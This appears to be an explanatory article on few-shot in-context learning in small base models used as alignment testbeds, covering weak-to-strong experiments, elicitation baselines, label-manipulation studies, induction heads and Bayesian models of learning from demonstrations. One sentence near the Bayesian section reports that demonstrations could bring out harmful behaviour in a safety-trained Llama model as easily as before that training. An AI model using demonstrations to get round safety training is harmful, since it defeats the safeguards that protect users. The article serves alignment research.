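# Few-shot in-context learning in small base models used for alignment research

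## Small base models, few-shot prompts and elicitation baselines

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers pretrain it by adjusting the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a very large collection of text well. A base model has had only this training, so it only continues text. Commercial assistants are base models that developers have trained further on human demonstrations and ratings. Given a question, a base model may produce an answer, but it may just as easily produce four more questions, because its training data also includes lists of questions, such as exam papers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) similarly describe the base version of GPT-4 as good at producing text like its pretraining data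 but not ready to follow instructions.

Few-shot prompting gets around this with little effort. The user puts a few solved examples, or demonstrations, before the question, so that the most likely continuation is an answer in the same form. Alignment researchers use it both as a tool and as a baseline for new methods. They often use it on small models, defined here as those with up to about 10 billion parameters (individual weights), where it is least dependable.

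### Why alignment researchers use small base models

Much of this research studies how people could get correct answers out of a model that is better at a task than they are, when nobody can supply reliable labels to train it on. Burns and colleagues proposed studying this problem with existing models, using a weaker model in place of the human supervisor and a stronger one in place of the future system. Any weaker and stronger pair will do, so the experiment doesn't need a state-of-the-art model, and it produces results quickly because it doesn't need human labellers.

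The original experiment used OpenAI's own GPT-4 family, which outsiders cannot freely fine-tune (train further on a particular task). EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated it on a smaller scale, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and retrain them. The group trained three models on each of 25 datasets, for a total of 75 fine-tuning runs before any variations. It then tried altered loss functions, extra rounds of relabelling and several kinds of probe (a small classifier fitted to a model's internal activations).

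Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, give their reasons for choosing a pair of this kind. They took Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak model and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong one because a substantial gap separates the two, the weak model still beats chance, and each fine-tuning run takes less than two hours. Nine AI agents then spent 800 cumulative hours proposing and testing training methods, at a total cost of about $18,000. The same number of trials on a model a hundred times larger would strain most budgets. (The weak model in this pair is a chat model. Only the strong one is a base model.)

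Open weights also matter because several elicitation methods read a model's activations, which a text-only interface does not expose. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) could compare prompts with probes on Llama 3.1 8B because they had access to both its token probabilities and its activations.

The strong model should be a base model because later training has already done part of the work under study. For example, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), the Llama 2 chat models were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and about 3 million preference judgements. It is hard to show that a method needs no human labels by testing it on a model already trained on so many.

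### A prompt for choosing between two answers

Judging which of two answers is better is a common test task, since the same judgement is used to train assistants. A complete few-shot prompt for it might look like this:

```
Each item gives a question and two answers, then names the better answer.

Question: Why does bread dough rise?
Answer A: Yeast gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles.
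Answer B: The flour melts in the warm bowl and swells.
Better answer: A

Question: How many minutes are there in two and a half hours?
Answer A: 125
Answer B: 150
Better answer: B

Question: Give me a word that rhymes with "light".
Answer A: Lamp
Answer B: Kite
Better answer: B

Question: What should I put on a minor burn from a hot pan?
Answer A: Cool running water, for ten minutes or more.
Answer B: Butter, rubbed in well.
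Better answer: A

Question: Why do we see lightning before we hear the thunder?
Answer A: The thunder only starts a few seconds after the flash.
Answer B: Light travels much faster than sound.
Better answer:
```

The four solved items are the demonstrations, and the fifth is the question under test. To score the model on a whole test set, the experimenter swaps in a new fifth item each time. The prompt ends at the colon, with no trailing space, because in many models the letter and the space before it form a single token.

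At that point the model has assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The experimenter looks up two of them, A and B, ignores the rest and takes the larger as the prediction. Suppose A has probability 0.12 and B has 0.36, with the remaining 0.52 spread over everything else. The model's prediction is B. Researchers usually work with the difference of the logarithms, or margin:

$$ m = \log p(A) - \log p(B) $$

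Here the margin is about −1.10. A positive margin means A and a negative one means B, and its size serves as a measure of confidence. Rescaling the two probabilities so that they sum to 1 gives the same information in another form:

$$ P(A) = \frac{p(A)}{p(A)+p(B)} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} $$

which comes to 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

The practice is standard, though the tokens and the prompt wording differ. Canavan and colleagues use the margin between a positive and a negative token as a "truth score". *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses the tokens "1" and "2" and rescales them as above. *System1-Arena* (2026) reads A, B, C and D for questions with four options, and counts both "Yes" and "yes" for yes/no questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues show the model a query and two responses, followed by the claim that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and compare True with False as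 the next token.

One alternative is to let the model write and then search its text for a verdict. For example, a prompt in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) asks for a one-sentence comparison and then, on a new line, a single letter. This suits a model trained to follow instructions, but a small base model may go off topic before it produces the letter, leaving the experimenter with no prediction.

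Reading token probabilities avoids this, but it always yields a prediction, even when the prompt has failed. If A has probability 0.0002 and B has 0.0001, A's rescaled probability is 67%, although the model assigned 99.97% of its probability to tokens that are not answers. The sum p(A) + p(B) is therefore worth recording next to the accuracy. The margin can also shift for reasons unrelated to the answers, such as a general preference for one letter or the order of the demonstrations.

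### Zero-shot, few-shot and in-context learning

Without the four demonstrations, the prompt would contain only the opening line and the last item. It would then be zero-shot, meaning that the model gets the question with no solved examples. The terms zero-shot and few-shot come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters. The paper used few-shot to mean as many demonstrations as would fit in the model's input, typically 10 to 100. Usage has since become looser. Burns and colleagues use five demonstrations, while Wen, Ankner and colleagues use up to 160 and call this many-shot prompting. In all of these cases the model's weights stay unchanged, which distinguishes prompting from fine-tuning.

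Brown and colleagues applied the phrase "in-context learning" to instructions as well as demonstrations. For judging baselines, it is more useful to limit the phrase to changes in a model's answers caused by demonstrations in the prompt, with no change to its weights. By this definition, a good few-shot score alone does not show in-context learning. If a model scores 70% both with and without demonstrations, the demonstrations have not improved its accuracy. The definition also leaves open, as Brown and colleagues deliberately did, whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining.

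### Knowledge, prompts and methods

Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability or knowledge it already has. Burns and colleagues contrast it with teaching. They argue that if a model can write complicated code, it plausibly also represents whether that code does what the user asked, so the supervisor only has to draw this out. Here, "knowledge" of a task means only that some procedure can get correct answers from the model without supplying them.

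A low score on a task can have quite different causes, and three questions help to keep them apart.

The usual way to test whether a model already has the knowledge for a task is to fine-tune it on correct labels and test it on questions it has not seen. This is good but imperfect evidence, since a large training set may teach the task as well as elicit what the model already knows. Sometimes the model has no relevant knowledge to elicit. Wen, Ankner and colleagues built a dataset of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better. Their label-free method did no better than guessing, as they expected, because no model could have known about this personal preference.

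In the same work, zero-shot accuracy was often no better than chance on three benchmarks, even with a carefully optimised prompt. The same models did much better with correct labels, so they had knowledge that the zero-shot prompt failed to elicit. Larger models can have this problem too. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues applied one of their methods to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. The margins they had read from the base model were too weak to correct any labels. They suspect their elicitation was at fault, because they had tried only a single-token choice between A and B.

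A paper introducing a new elicitation method usually aims to show that the method brings out more from a model than a prompt does. This claim depends on the prompt used for comparison, and a gain over the first prompt someone tried is a much weaker result than a gain over a good one.

### Baselines, ceilings and the gap between them

Few-shot prompting can serve as a baseline, the simple method that a new one must beat, or as a ceiling, the score reached with full access to correct labels. Canavan and colleagues use few-shot prompting with randomly assigned labels as a baseline and few-shot prompting with correct ("golden") labels as the ceiling for prompting methods. Readers therefore can't interpret a table row marked "few-shot" without knowing where the labels came from. A golden few-shot score is also a sensible ceiling only if the model can make use of demonstrations.

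In experiments with a weak supervisor and a strong student, the common measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It takes three scores on the same test set. The weak supervisor is a small model fine-tuned on correct labels. The student is a larger model fine-tuned on the supervisor's predictions, mistakes included. The ceiling is another copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on correct labels. Then

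$$ \text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}} $$

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student copies its supervisor perfectly, including the errors, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. It is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, so a student at 58% would have a PGR of −0.1.

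The formula also works for a student that is prompted instead of trained, so it gives different methods a common scale. However, PGR is more sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. One point of noise in the student's score moves PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when it is 2 points. EleutherAI left four of its datasets out of its further results because all three models scored almost perfectly on them. The ceiling is also a convention. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that the strong model trained on correct labels is not a true upper bound, because the weak supervisor gets some questions right that the strong model misses. Raising the ceiling in the example to 90% would lower the same student's PGR from 0.5 to 0.33.

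### How a weak few-shot baseline misleads

In the same example, suppose the researchers also report a few-shot baseline of 52%, but the score is that low only because the model answered A to almost every question, and a repaired prompt scores 71%. The new method, at 70%, appears to have drawn out 18 points' worth of knowledge that prompting could not reach, when it has actually added nothing over the repaired prompt. A reader who looks only at PGR will not notice, because the formula does not include the few-shot score and PGR is still 0.5.

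Simple baselines are worth testing seriously. Wen, Ankner and colleagues proposed an elaborate search procedure, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), for labelling data with no human input. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested much simpler methods on the same datasets. One was to prompt the model with labels it had predicted in an earlier round. Canavan and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote that paper, report that this method produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with far less compute.

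The error can also make the new method look worse than it is. Internal Coherence Maximization depends on in-context learning because it scores a set of labels by how well the model predicts each one when the others are in its prompt. If a small model's predictions hardly respond to the labels in its prompt, a correct set and a scrambled set will score about the same, and the scores can't guide the search. The method would look worthless, but the result would be very little evidence of how it performs on a model that does respond to the labels.

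Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested a prompt of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words long, as an alignment baseline on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt typically made the small models worse at language and coding tasks, while the larger ones performed about the same with or without it. Askell, Bai and colleagues guessed that it confused the small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that research directions involving in-context learning mostly failed in their experiments, and blame the limited capabilities of small models. They may well be right, but they give no score for Qwen3-4B-Base with correct labels in its prompt, and without one it is hard to tell whether the ideas were bad or the model could not carry them out.

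## How in-context learning changes with model size

The idea that larger models learn better from a prompt comes from the GPT-3 paper. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and tested each with and without demonstrations. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They cautioned that the average was not a rigorous measurement.

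Accuracy on individual benchmarks changes less regularly with model size. This table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the eight versions, first without demonstrations and then with 15 to 64 of them. The middle version is close in size to the models that alignment researchers use today.

| Benchmark | 125M | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (average) | 40.6 → 50.2 | 52.3 → 63.6 | 58.2 → 73.2 |
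| BoolQ | 49.7 → 43.1 | 65.4 → 70.0 | 60.5 → 77.5 |
| RTE | 47.7 → 52.3 | 55.2 → 49.5 | 63.5 → 72.9 |
| LAMBADA | 42.7 → 22.0 | 70.3 → 79.1 | 76.2 → 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.2 → 7.0 | 38.7 → 51.6 | 64.3 → 71.2 |
| HellaSwag | 33.7 → 33.5 | 67.4 → 67.3 | 78.9 → 79.3 |

SuperGLUE is a suite of language-understanding tests that includes BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, and RTE, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The suite's average fits the general trend, with a gain of 9.6 points at 125M and 15 at 175B. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, demonstrations nearly halved the smallest model's score and added ten points to the largest one's. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the gain went against the trend above 6.7B, falling from 12.9 points at that size to 6.9 at 175B. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose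 the most plausible continuation of a text, demonstrations made almost no difference at any size. The 6.7B model gained on four of the six rows, lost on RTE and stayed level on HellaSwag, so an experimenter could not have predicted the effect of demonstrations from its size alone.

Part of the gain in small models comes from demonstrations showing the format of an answer. On CB, another SuperGLUE test, which has three possible labels, the 125M version scored 0% with no demonstrations and 42.9% with 32. Random guessing among the labels would have beaten 0%, so the zero-shot score is poor evidence of the model's ability at the task. The few-shot score is still low for a three-way choice.

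### An unfamiliar task for Qwen3

Small models now train on far more text than they did in 2020, when GPT-3 was released. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each trained on 36 trillion tokens. To get tasks that the models could not have learned in training, they wrote 100 rules for turning one eight-bit string into another. A rule might reverse the string, flip every bit, or fill the string with whichever bit was more common. Most rules chained two such steps.

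Each trial used two randomly chosen digits to stand for 0 and 1. If 3 stands for 0 and 7 for 1, a demonstration of reversal could be 3373777337773733, in which the first eight digits are the input and the last eight the output. There is no arrow or space between them, and another random digit separates one demonstration from the next. The model had to produce all eight digits of a new output correctly. Each figure below is based on 800 trials, eight for each rule, and has a standard error of 2 to 4 points.

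| Demonstrations | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 14.0% |
| 8 | 19.5% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 19.6% | 20.6% |
| 32 | 16.8% | 20.4% | 24.8% | 27.9% | 25.5% |
| 128 | 23.6% | 28.5% | 29.4% | 32.2% | 33.8% |

The five model sizes are indistinguishable with one demonstration, and the 0.6B model still matches the 8B model with eight. The sizes separate only with more demonstrations. Breslow and colleagues fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations for each size. Every size started at about 12%, but larger models gained more from each doubling of the demonstrations, and the slope at 14B was more than twice the slope at 0.6B. An experiment that stopped at five or eight demonstrations would not have shown this difference.

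The models' accuracy with few demonstrations is mostly luck, because about a quarter of the correct outputs are one digit repeated eight times and the models often produced such strings. A fairer baseline is always giving the most common output in the prompt. Every model larger than 0.6B reliably beat this baseline, but only with 128 demonstrations. The 0.6B model's advantage over it was never consistently significant.

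These scores probably understate what the same models can do with a normal prompt. After 128 demonstrations of copying a string unchanged, Qwen3 14B copied a new one correctly in one trial out of eight. Yet Qwen3 base models learn to copy easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples, and writing the strings with 0s and 1s raised scores sharply. The unusual format was deliberate, because the models had seen ordinary bit strings in training. The result still helps interpret the automated weak-to-strong experiment described earlier, whose strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base. That model's accuracy more than doubled with demonstrations here, so it must be capable of some in-context learning, but how much it would gain on preference judgements is unknown.

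### Recognising a task and learning one

A 125M model gained 43 points on CB from 32 demonstrations, while a much better-trained 0.6B model gained little on bit strings from 128, probably because the models used the demonstrations in different ways. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task recognition, in which a model uses demonstrations to identify a task and then solves it with knowledge from pretraining, from task learning, in which it gets the solution from the demonstrations themselves.

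*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee) tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-tuned model of undisclosed size, on an arithmetic puzzle. The prompt gave the examples 1 @ 5 = 7, 2 @ 10 = 13 and 4 @ 4 = 9. The rule is to add the numbers and then add one, so 5 @ 8 is 14. The model gave 13, the answer for ordinary addition, a probability of 93%, and gave 14 less than 1%. After 30 more examples, the probability of 13 fell to 12% and that of 14 rose to 66%. The first examples mainly evoked ordinary addition, which nearly fit them, and the model needed many more to favor the unfamiliar rule.

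Most alignment tasks depend more on recognition than on learning from the demonstrations. A model trained on enough reviews, arguments and corrections already has some basis for judging which of two answers is more helpful, so the demonstrations only have to show that this is the task. The hidden preference for poems that mention the sun, described earlier, is at the other extreme, because a model could learn it only from correctly labelled examples.

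To separate the two abilities, researchers run the same few-shot prompt with three sets of labels:

- Correct ("gold") labels measure ordinary few-shot performance.
- Labels drawn at random from the task's own set, such as "positive" and "negative", measure recognition. They still show what kind of task this is, but they carry no information about which input goes with which label.
- Meaningless labels, such as symbols used consistently in place of "positive" and "negative", measure learning, since only the demonstrations can show what the symbols stand for.

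Wang and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues (2023) used this method and found task recognition in models with only 350 million parameters, while task learning usually appeared in models with billions. This is the main evidence that the two abilities appear at different model sizes, and it puts many current testbeds near the size where task learning starts.

The method is imperfect because meaningless labels do not remove all prior knowledge. If # marks every positive review and @ every negative one, the model can still use prior knowledge of sentiment and only has to learn which symbol goes with which sentiment. Learning a bit-string rule requires much more, so success with symbol labels would not predict success on bit strings, even though researchers describe both as task learning.

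### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

In the best-known of these experiments, Min and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that this barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. It mattered more that the prompt showed the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the overall format. When a model had no other way to know the possible labels, even random English words in the label position worked better than leaving it empty. These results fit recognition well, and they are why few-shot prompts with random labels can serve as a baseline.

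Min and colleagues chose demonstrations without regard to the question, which may be why random labels lowered accuracy only slightly. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) picked demonstrations that resembled the question, and random labels then significantly lowered accuracy on almost all the datasets tried. A wrong label on a nearly identical example presumably influences the model's answer more than one on an unrelated example.

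Random labels are also a mild test, because in a task with two equally common labels, about half of them will be correct by chance. Flipping the labels makes all of them wrong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested flipped labels on LLaMa and Falcon models, averaging over 100 runs. Where the models had done better than chance, flipping the labels usually made them significantly worse, so the labels did affect the answers, at least when all of them were wrong.

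*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) uses flipped labels to compare model sizes in several families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. For example, every demonstration might label positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive, while the experimenter scores the answers against the true labels. A model that relies on the usual meaning of the words will still score well, but one that learns the reversed mapping will score below 50%. A low score on this test therefore indicates successful in-context learning.

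When the labels in the examples were reversed, small models mostly answered as if the labels were normal, while large models could follow the reversal. The ability to use meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" also appeared mainly in larger models. Instruction tuning strengthened both the learning of new mappings and the reliance on labels' usual meanings, but it had a larger effect on the reliance on usual meanings, so a result from a chat model may not hold for its base model.

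Random labels reduce accuracy much more when the model can't rely on recognizing the task. In a separate test, Breslow and colleagues asked Evo2 7B, a model trained only on DNA sequences, to tell promoters (stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins) from other DNA. They coded the two labels as runs of arbitrarily chosen letters and changed the coding on every trial, so the model could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations. Accuracy was 63.6% with sixteen demonstrations and fell to 50.2%, which is chance, when their labels were shuffled.

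Because small base models are insensitive to labels, mistakes in the demonstrations may do little harm, but correct labels may not help much either. If a model scores about the same with correct and random labels, the prompt has probably only helped it identify the task, so its score is a weak substitute for a performance ceiling.

### How induction heads copy a pattern

Part of the machinery behind in-context learning is fairly well understood. Most language models are transformers, made of layers that each contain several attention heads. An attention head lets the model bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the probability of B. The standard account has four steps:

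1. In an early layer, another head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position that holds B now also records that A came before.
2. The model reaches the second A.
3. In a later layer, the induction head compares this A with what earlier positions have recorded, and finds the position preceded by A.
4. It copies the token at that position, which is B, towards the output.

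Step 3 uses the output of step 1, so the mechanism needs at least two layers. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar minimum in toy models trained on artificial sequences. Only models with three or more layers learned in context, although the one- and two-layer models had the same training compute.

In the sample prompt from the previous section, each solved item ends with "Better answer:" and a letter. At the last colon, an exact-match induction head would find the earlier colons and copy the letters that followed them (A, B, B and A). This usefully makes A and B more probable than other tokens, but it doesn't indicate which answer is better. For that, the model needs to match examples by meaning. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version of the mechanism, in which the head finds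 something similar earlier in the text and continues by analogy. It also cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who traced most few-shot performance to heads that carry a compact representation of the task. These heads develop out of induction heads during training.

### Random-word tasks in Pythia and Llama

To test the limits of simple copying, Niu and colleagues used ten Pythia models and three Llama 3 base models. The Pythia family, from EleutherAI, ranges from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and all its models were trained on the same data. The prompts were randomly chosen words, so the models could not have memorised them. Each score comes from 1,000 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if the right token was the model's most probable continuation.

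In the first row of the table, a sequence of ten words is repeated after a gap, and the model must give the word that originally came next. The second row uses the same task, but ten unrelated words are inserted into the sequence, different ones each time. In the next two rows, the demonstrations show lists of four words with one word picked out, and the model must pick the word in the same position from a new list. In the final row, the model must give the arbitrary label for whichever of two marker words appears in a list with ten distractors.

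| Task (accuracy, %) | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 12B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a repeated sequence | 4.8 | 51.8 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The same, with inserted words | 0.2 | 8.7 | 45.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 88.7 | 93.7 |
| Pick the last of four words | 0.0 | 16.2 | 62.6 | 89.3 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 99.1 |
| Pick the second of four words | 0.0 | 2.8 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 22.4 | 12.4 | 40.0 |
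| Label a list by its marker word | 18.6 | 37.1 | 65.7 | 60.5 | 66.9 | 57.4 | 71.8 |

Models with 410M or more parameters are almost perfect at exact copying, so a 4B or 8B model that does badly with demonstrations is unlikely to lack basic induction. Models do worse on harder variants, such as picking out the second of four words. Pythia 12B scores below the 25% expected from random choice on this task, and Llama 3.1 8B scores 40%. Llama is almost always right when the target is the last word, although that rule is equally simple to state.

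Niu and colleagues found that even plain copying became less accurate as the words became rarer. Olsson and colleagues (2022), who did much of the original work on induction heads, had claimed that models continue such patterns regardless of what A and B are. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, where common pieces of text tend to come first. The correlation between this position and accuracy was −0.76 for Pythia 12B and strongly negative at every size. They conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a general symbolic algorithm.

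Pythia also comes with checkpoints, copies of each model saved at intervals during training. The gap between common and rare words was widest when copying first appeared, at around step 1,000, and stabilized by about step 20,000 of 143,000. It was similar across model sizes, so neither more training nor more parameters looks likely to remove it. In contrast, accuracy at translating single words from a few examples improved gradually through training and with model size, which is unsurprising because the task requires vocabulary as well as the pattern.

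### A Bayesian account

Recognition and learning can be put into one framework. Suppose that before reading any demonstrations, a model gives some weight to each task the prompt might be about. Each demonstration shifts weight towards the tasks that would make it likely. For two candidate tasks, Bayes' theorem gives

$$ \text{odds after } n \text{ demonstrations} = \text{prior odds} \times r^{n} $$

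where r is the likelihood ratio: the probability of one demonstration's label under the demonstrated task, divided by its probability under the rival task.

The flipped-label experiment can serve as an example, with invented numbers. The rival task is to use "positive" and "negative" in their usual sense, and the prior odds are 9 to 1 against the flipped task. Model X gives each flipped label a probability of 0.8 under the flipped task and 0.2 under the usual one, so r, the ratio of the two, is 4. After one demonstration the odds are 9 to 4 against the flipped task, and after two they are 16 to 9 in favour of it.

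Model Y distinguishes the tasks less sharply, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so r is about 1.22. It takes 11 demonstrations to pass even odds. The table shows how much weight each model gives the flipped task.

| Demonstrations | Model X (r = 4) | Model Y (r ≈ 1.22) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 23% |
| 11 | over 99% | 50% |
| 32 | over 99% | 99% |

Both X and Y can learn the flipped task, but Y needs more than five demonstrations, so an experimenter who used only five would wrongly conclude that Y can't learn it. Y's success would also be fragile. Even when it assigns the flipped task a probability of 1, it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.55, which is a log-odds margin of about 0.2. A slight preference for one label word could easily outweigh that.

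Arora and colleagues developed this idea into a formula for the probability of the demonstrated answer after n demonstrations:

$$ p_n = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-} $$

Here ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior weights of the demonstrated task and its rival, and P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under each task. K is efficiency, meaning how much of a full Bayesian update the model makes from one demonstration. The example above uses K = 1. A model with X's probabilities but a K of 0.14 would shift its weight between the tasks about as slowly as Y. In these terms, the Qwen3 models had similar starting points but differed in how much they gained from each demonstration.

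Using artificial data, Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve from their toy models. It predicted the rest with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best alternative. When fitted to the whole curve, it did slightly worse than the alternatives. They also applied it to real models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results suggested that safety training had made harmful behaviour less probable at the start of a prompt but no harder to bring out with demonstrations. These findings don't prove that a transformer carries out Bayesian updating, since different mechanisms can produce the same curve. The Bayesian account also leaves out the order of the demonstrations, which can matter a lot in practice.

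Lin and Lee add a further distinction, between the evidence in the inputs and the evidence in the labels. Their mathematical model concerns simple linear functions. With few demonstrations the inputs dominate and bring up a familiar task, whereas with many the labels do and the model learns a new one. This leads to two predictions:

- With random labels, error should fall at first, as the inputs identify the task, and then rise as misleading labels accumulate.
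- With correct labels, error can rise at first if a few examples bring up the wrong familiar task, and fall later.

Min and colleagues' result should therefore depend on how many demonstrations the prompt contains. The second prediction resembles GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where one demonstration lowered the 175B model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5% and 15 raised it to 86.4%. Most of the dips in the Qwen3 results are too small to distinguish from noise, though they may look like the same effect.

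### Why size alone does not decide

The tables above show several cases where a smaller model beat a larger one. Pythia 2.8B beat Pythia 12B at continuing interrupted sequences, and Llama 3.2 1B beat both. But Llama 3.2 1B did worse than Pythia 410M at labelling a list by its marker word.

A study of instruction-tuned models gives a more direct counterexample. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 of them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, with and without three demonstrations. They ran each test with letters, digits and Roman numerals as the option labels. Averaging the three gives these changes for the Qwen models, in percentage points:

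| Model size | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change with three demonstrations | +0.2 | +1.9 | +4.9 | −1.4 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +4.5 |

The 1.5B, 3B, 32B and 72B models benefited, though the gain at 32B is very small and the 72B figure comes from only about 700 questions. The 0.5B, 7B and 14B models did not benefit meaningfully. OLMo-2, another open family, also showed no advantage for size. With letters as labels, its 1B model gained 2.9 points and its 32B model gained 0.2.

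These are instruction-tuned models rather than base models, so the results can't be applied directly to the testbeds discussed here. An instruction-tuned model can already work out the task from the instruction, which leaves less for demonstrations to add. Answers also counted only if they matched the required label exactly. On the same questions, a Llama 8B model's score rose by 27 points with letters as labels and fell by 14 with digits. Changes that large must have more to do with producing the label than with knowing the answer. The study does show that a few demonstrations can help a 3B model more than a 14B model from the same family.

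Training data is one likely reason for such exceptions. Wang and colleagues followed MiniCPM-2B and Pythia-2.8B through pretraining. MiniCPM's few-shot accuracy rose when its developers began mixing in high-quality labelled data, whereas Pythia had no such phase and its accuracy only fluctuated towards the end. The comparison is only suggestive, because MiniCPM also trained on more tokens, about 1 trillion compared with Pythia's 300 billion.

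The same work proposes that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, with one often improving as the other gets worse. In some models this happened in more than half of the intervals between checkpoints, but two scores that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time. Stronger evidence is that models with more intense competition ended with lower few-shot accuracy (a correlation of −0.71), although the ten models also differed in size and training data.

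The prompt's resemblance to the training text also matters. On the bit-string tasks, the DNA model Evo2 7B, given DNA letters in place of digits, reached 41.0% with 128 demonstrations, compared with 32.2% for Qwen3 8B. The two models differ in architecture, and Breslow and colleagues accept that their format may have favoured Evo2. Evo2's training data consists entirely of long runs of four letters, while long runs of digits are rare in ordinary text. This suggests writing demonstrations for alignment experiments in a form that a base model has probably seen many times, such as a quiz with an answer key.

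A model that can learn in context on easy tasks may still fail on hard ones. Qwen3 14B was almost perfect on bit-string rules with a constant output, but fell below 20% when the output depended on four of the input bits. A researcher who tested only one of these rules could have reported either excellent or negligible in-context learning. The difficulty of preference judgements is hard to rate in the same way, because they depend on many features of an answer that nobody has listed. It is safer to test a small model on an easy task in the same format first.

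The number of demonstrations is the easiest factor to change. Brown and colleagues were limited to inputs of 2,048 tokens, while the two smallest Qwen3 models accept 32,000 and the larger ones 128,000. If a preference item takes 200 tokens, 128 demonstrations take 25,600, which fits in any of the Qwen3 models. Testing a small model with 0, 4, 16, 64 and 128 demonstrations, each with correct labels and then with random ones, would show whether it is slow to learn from its prompt or is not learning from the labels at all.

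## How wording, order and label preferences distort few-shot scores

A model can have the knowledge a task needs, respond to its demonstrations and still score near chance. Suppose the correct answer is A for half the questions in a test and B for the other half, and the model's margin, log p(A) − log p(B), is about 1.5 when A is correct and about 0.5 when B is. The margin separates the two kinds of question perfectly, but it is always positive, so the model always answers A and scores 50%. Subtracting 1 from every margin would raise the score to 100%.

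Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found a similar real case in *Calibrate Before Use*. They prompted GPT-3 to label film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model gave many negative sentences a probability above 0.5 of being positive. Raising the cutoff for a positive label to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy.

Accuracy alone does not distinguish such a model from one that is guessing. A more useful measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is how often a randomly chosen A question gets a higher margin than a randomly chosen B question. It is 100% in the invented example and about 50% for a model that guesses. Adding a constant to every margin does not change it.

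### Majority, recent and common labels

Zhao and colleagues traced these shifts to three preferences, which they studied mainly in the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3.

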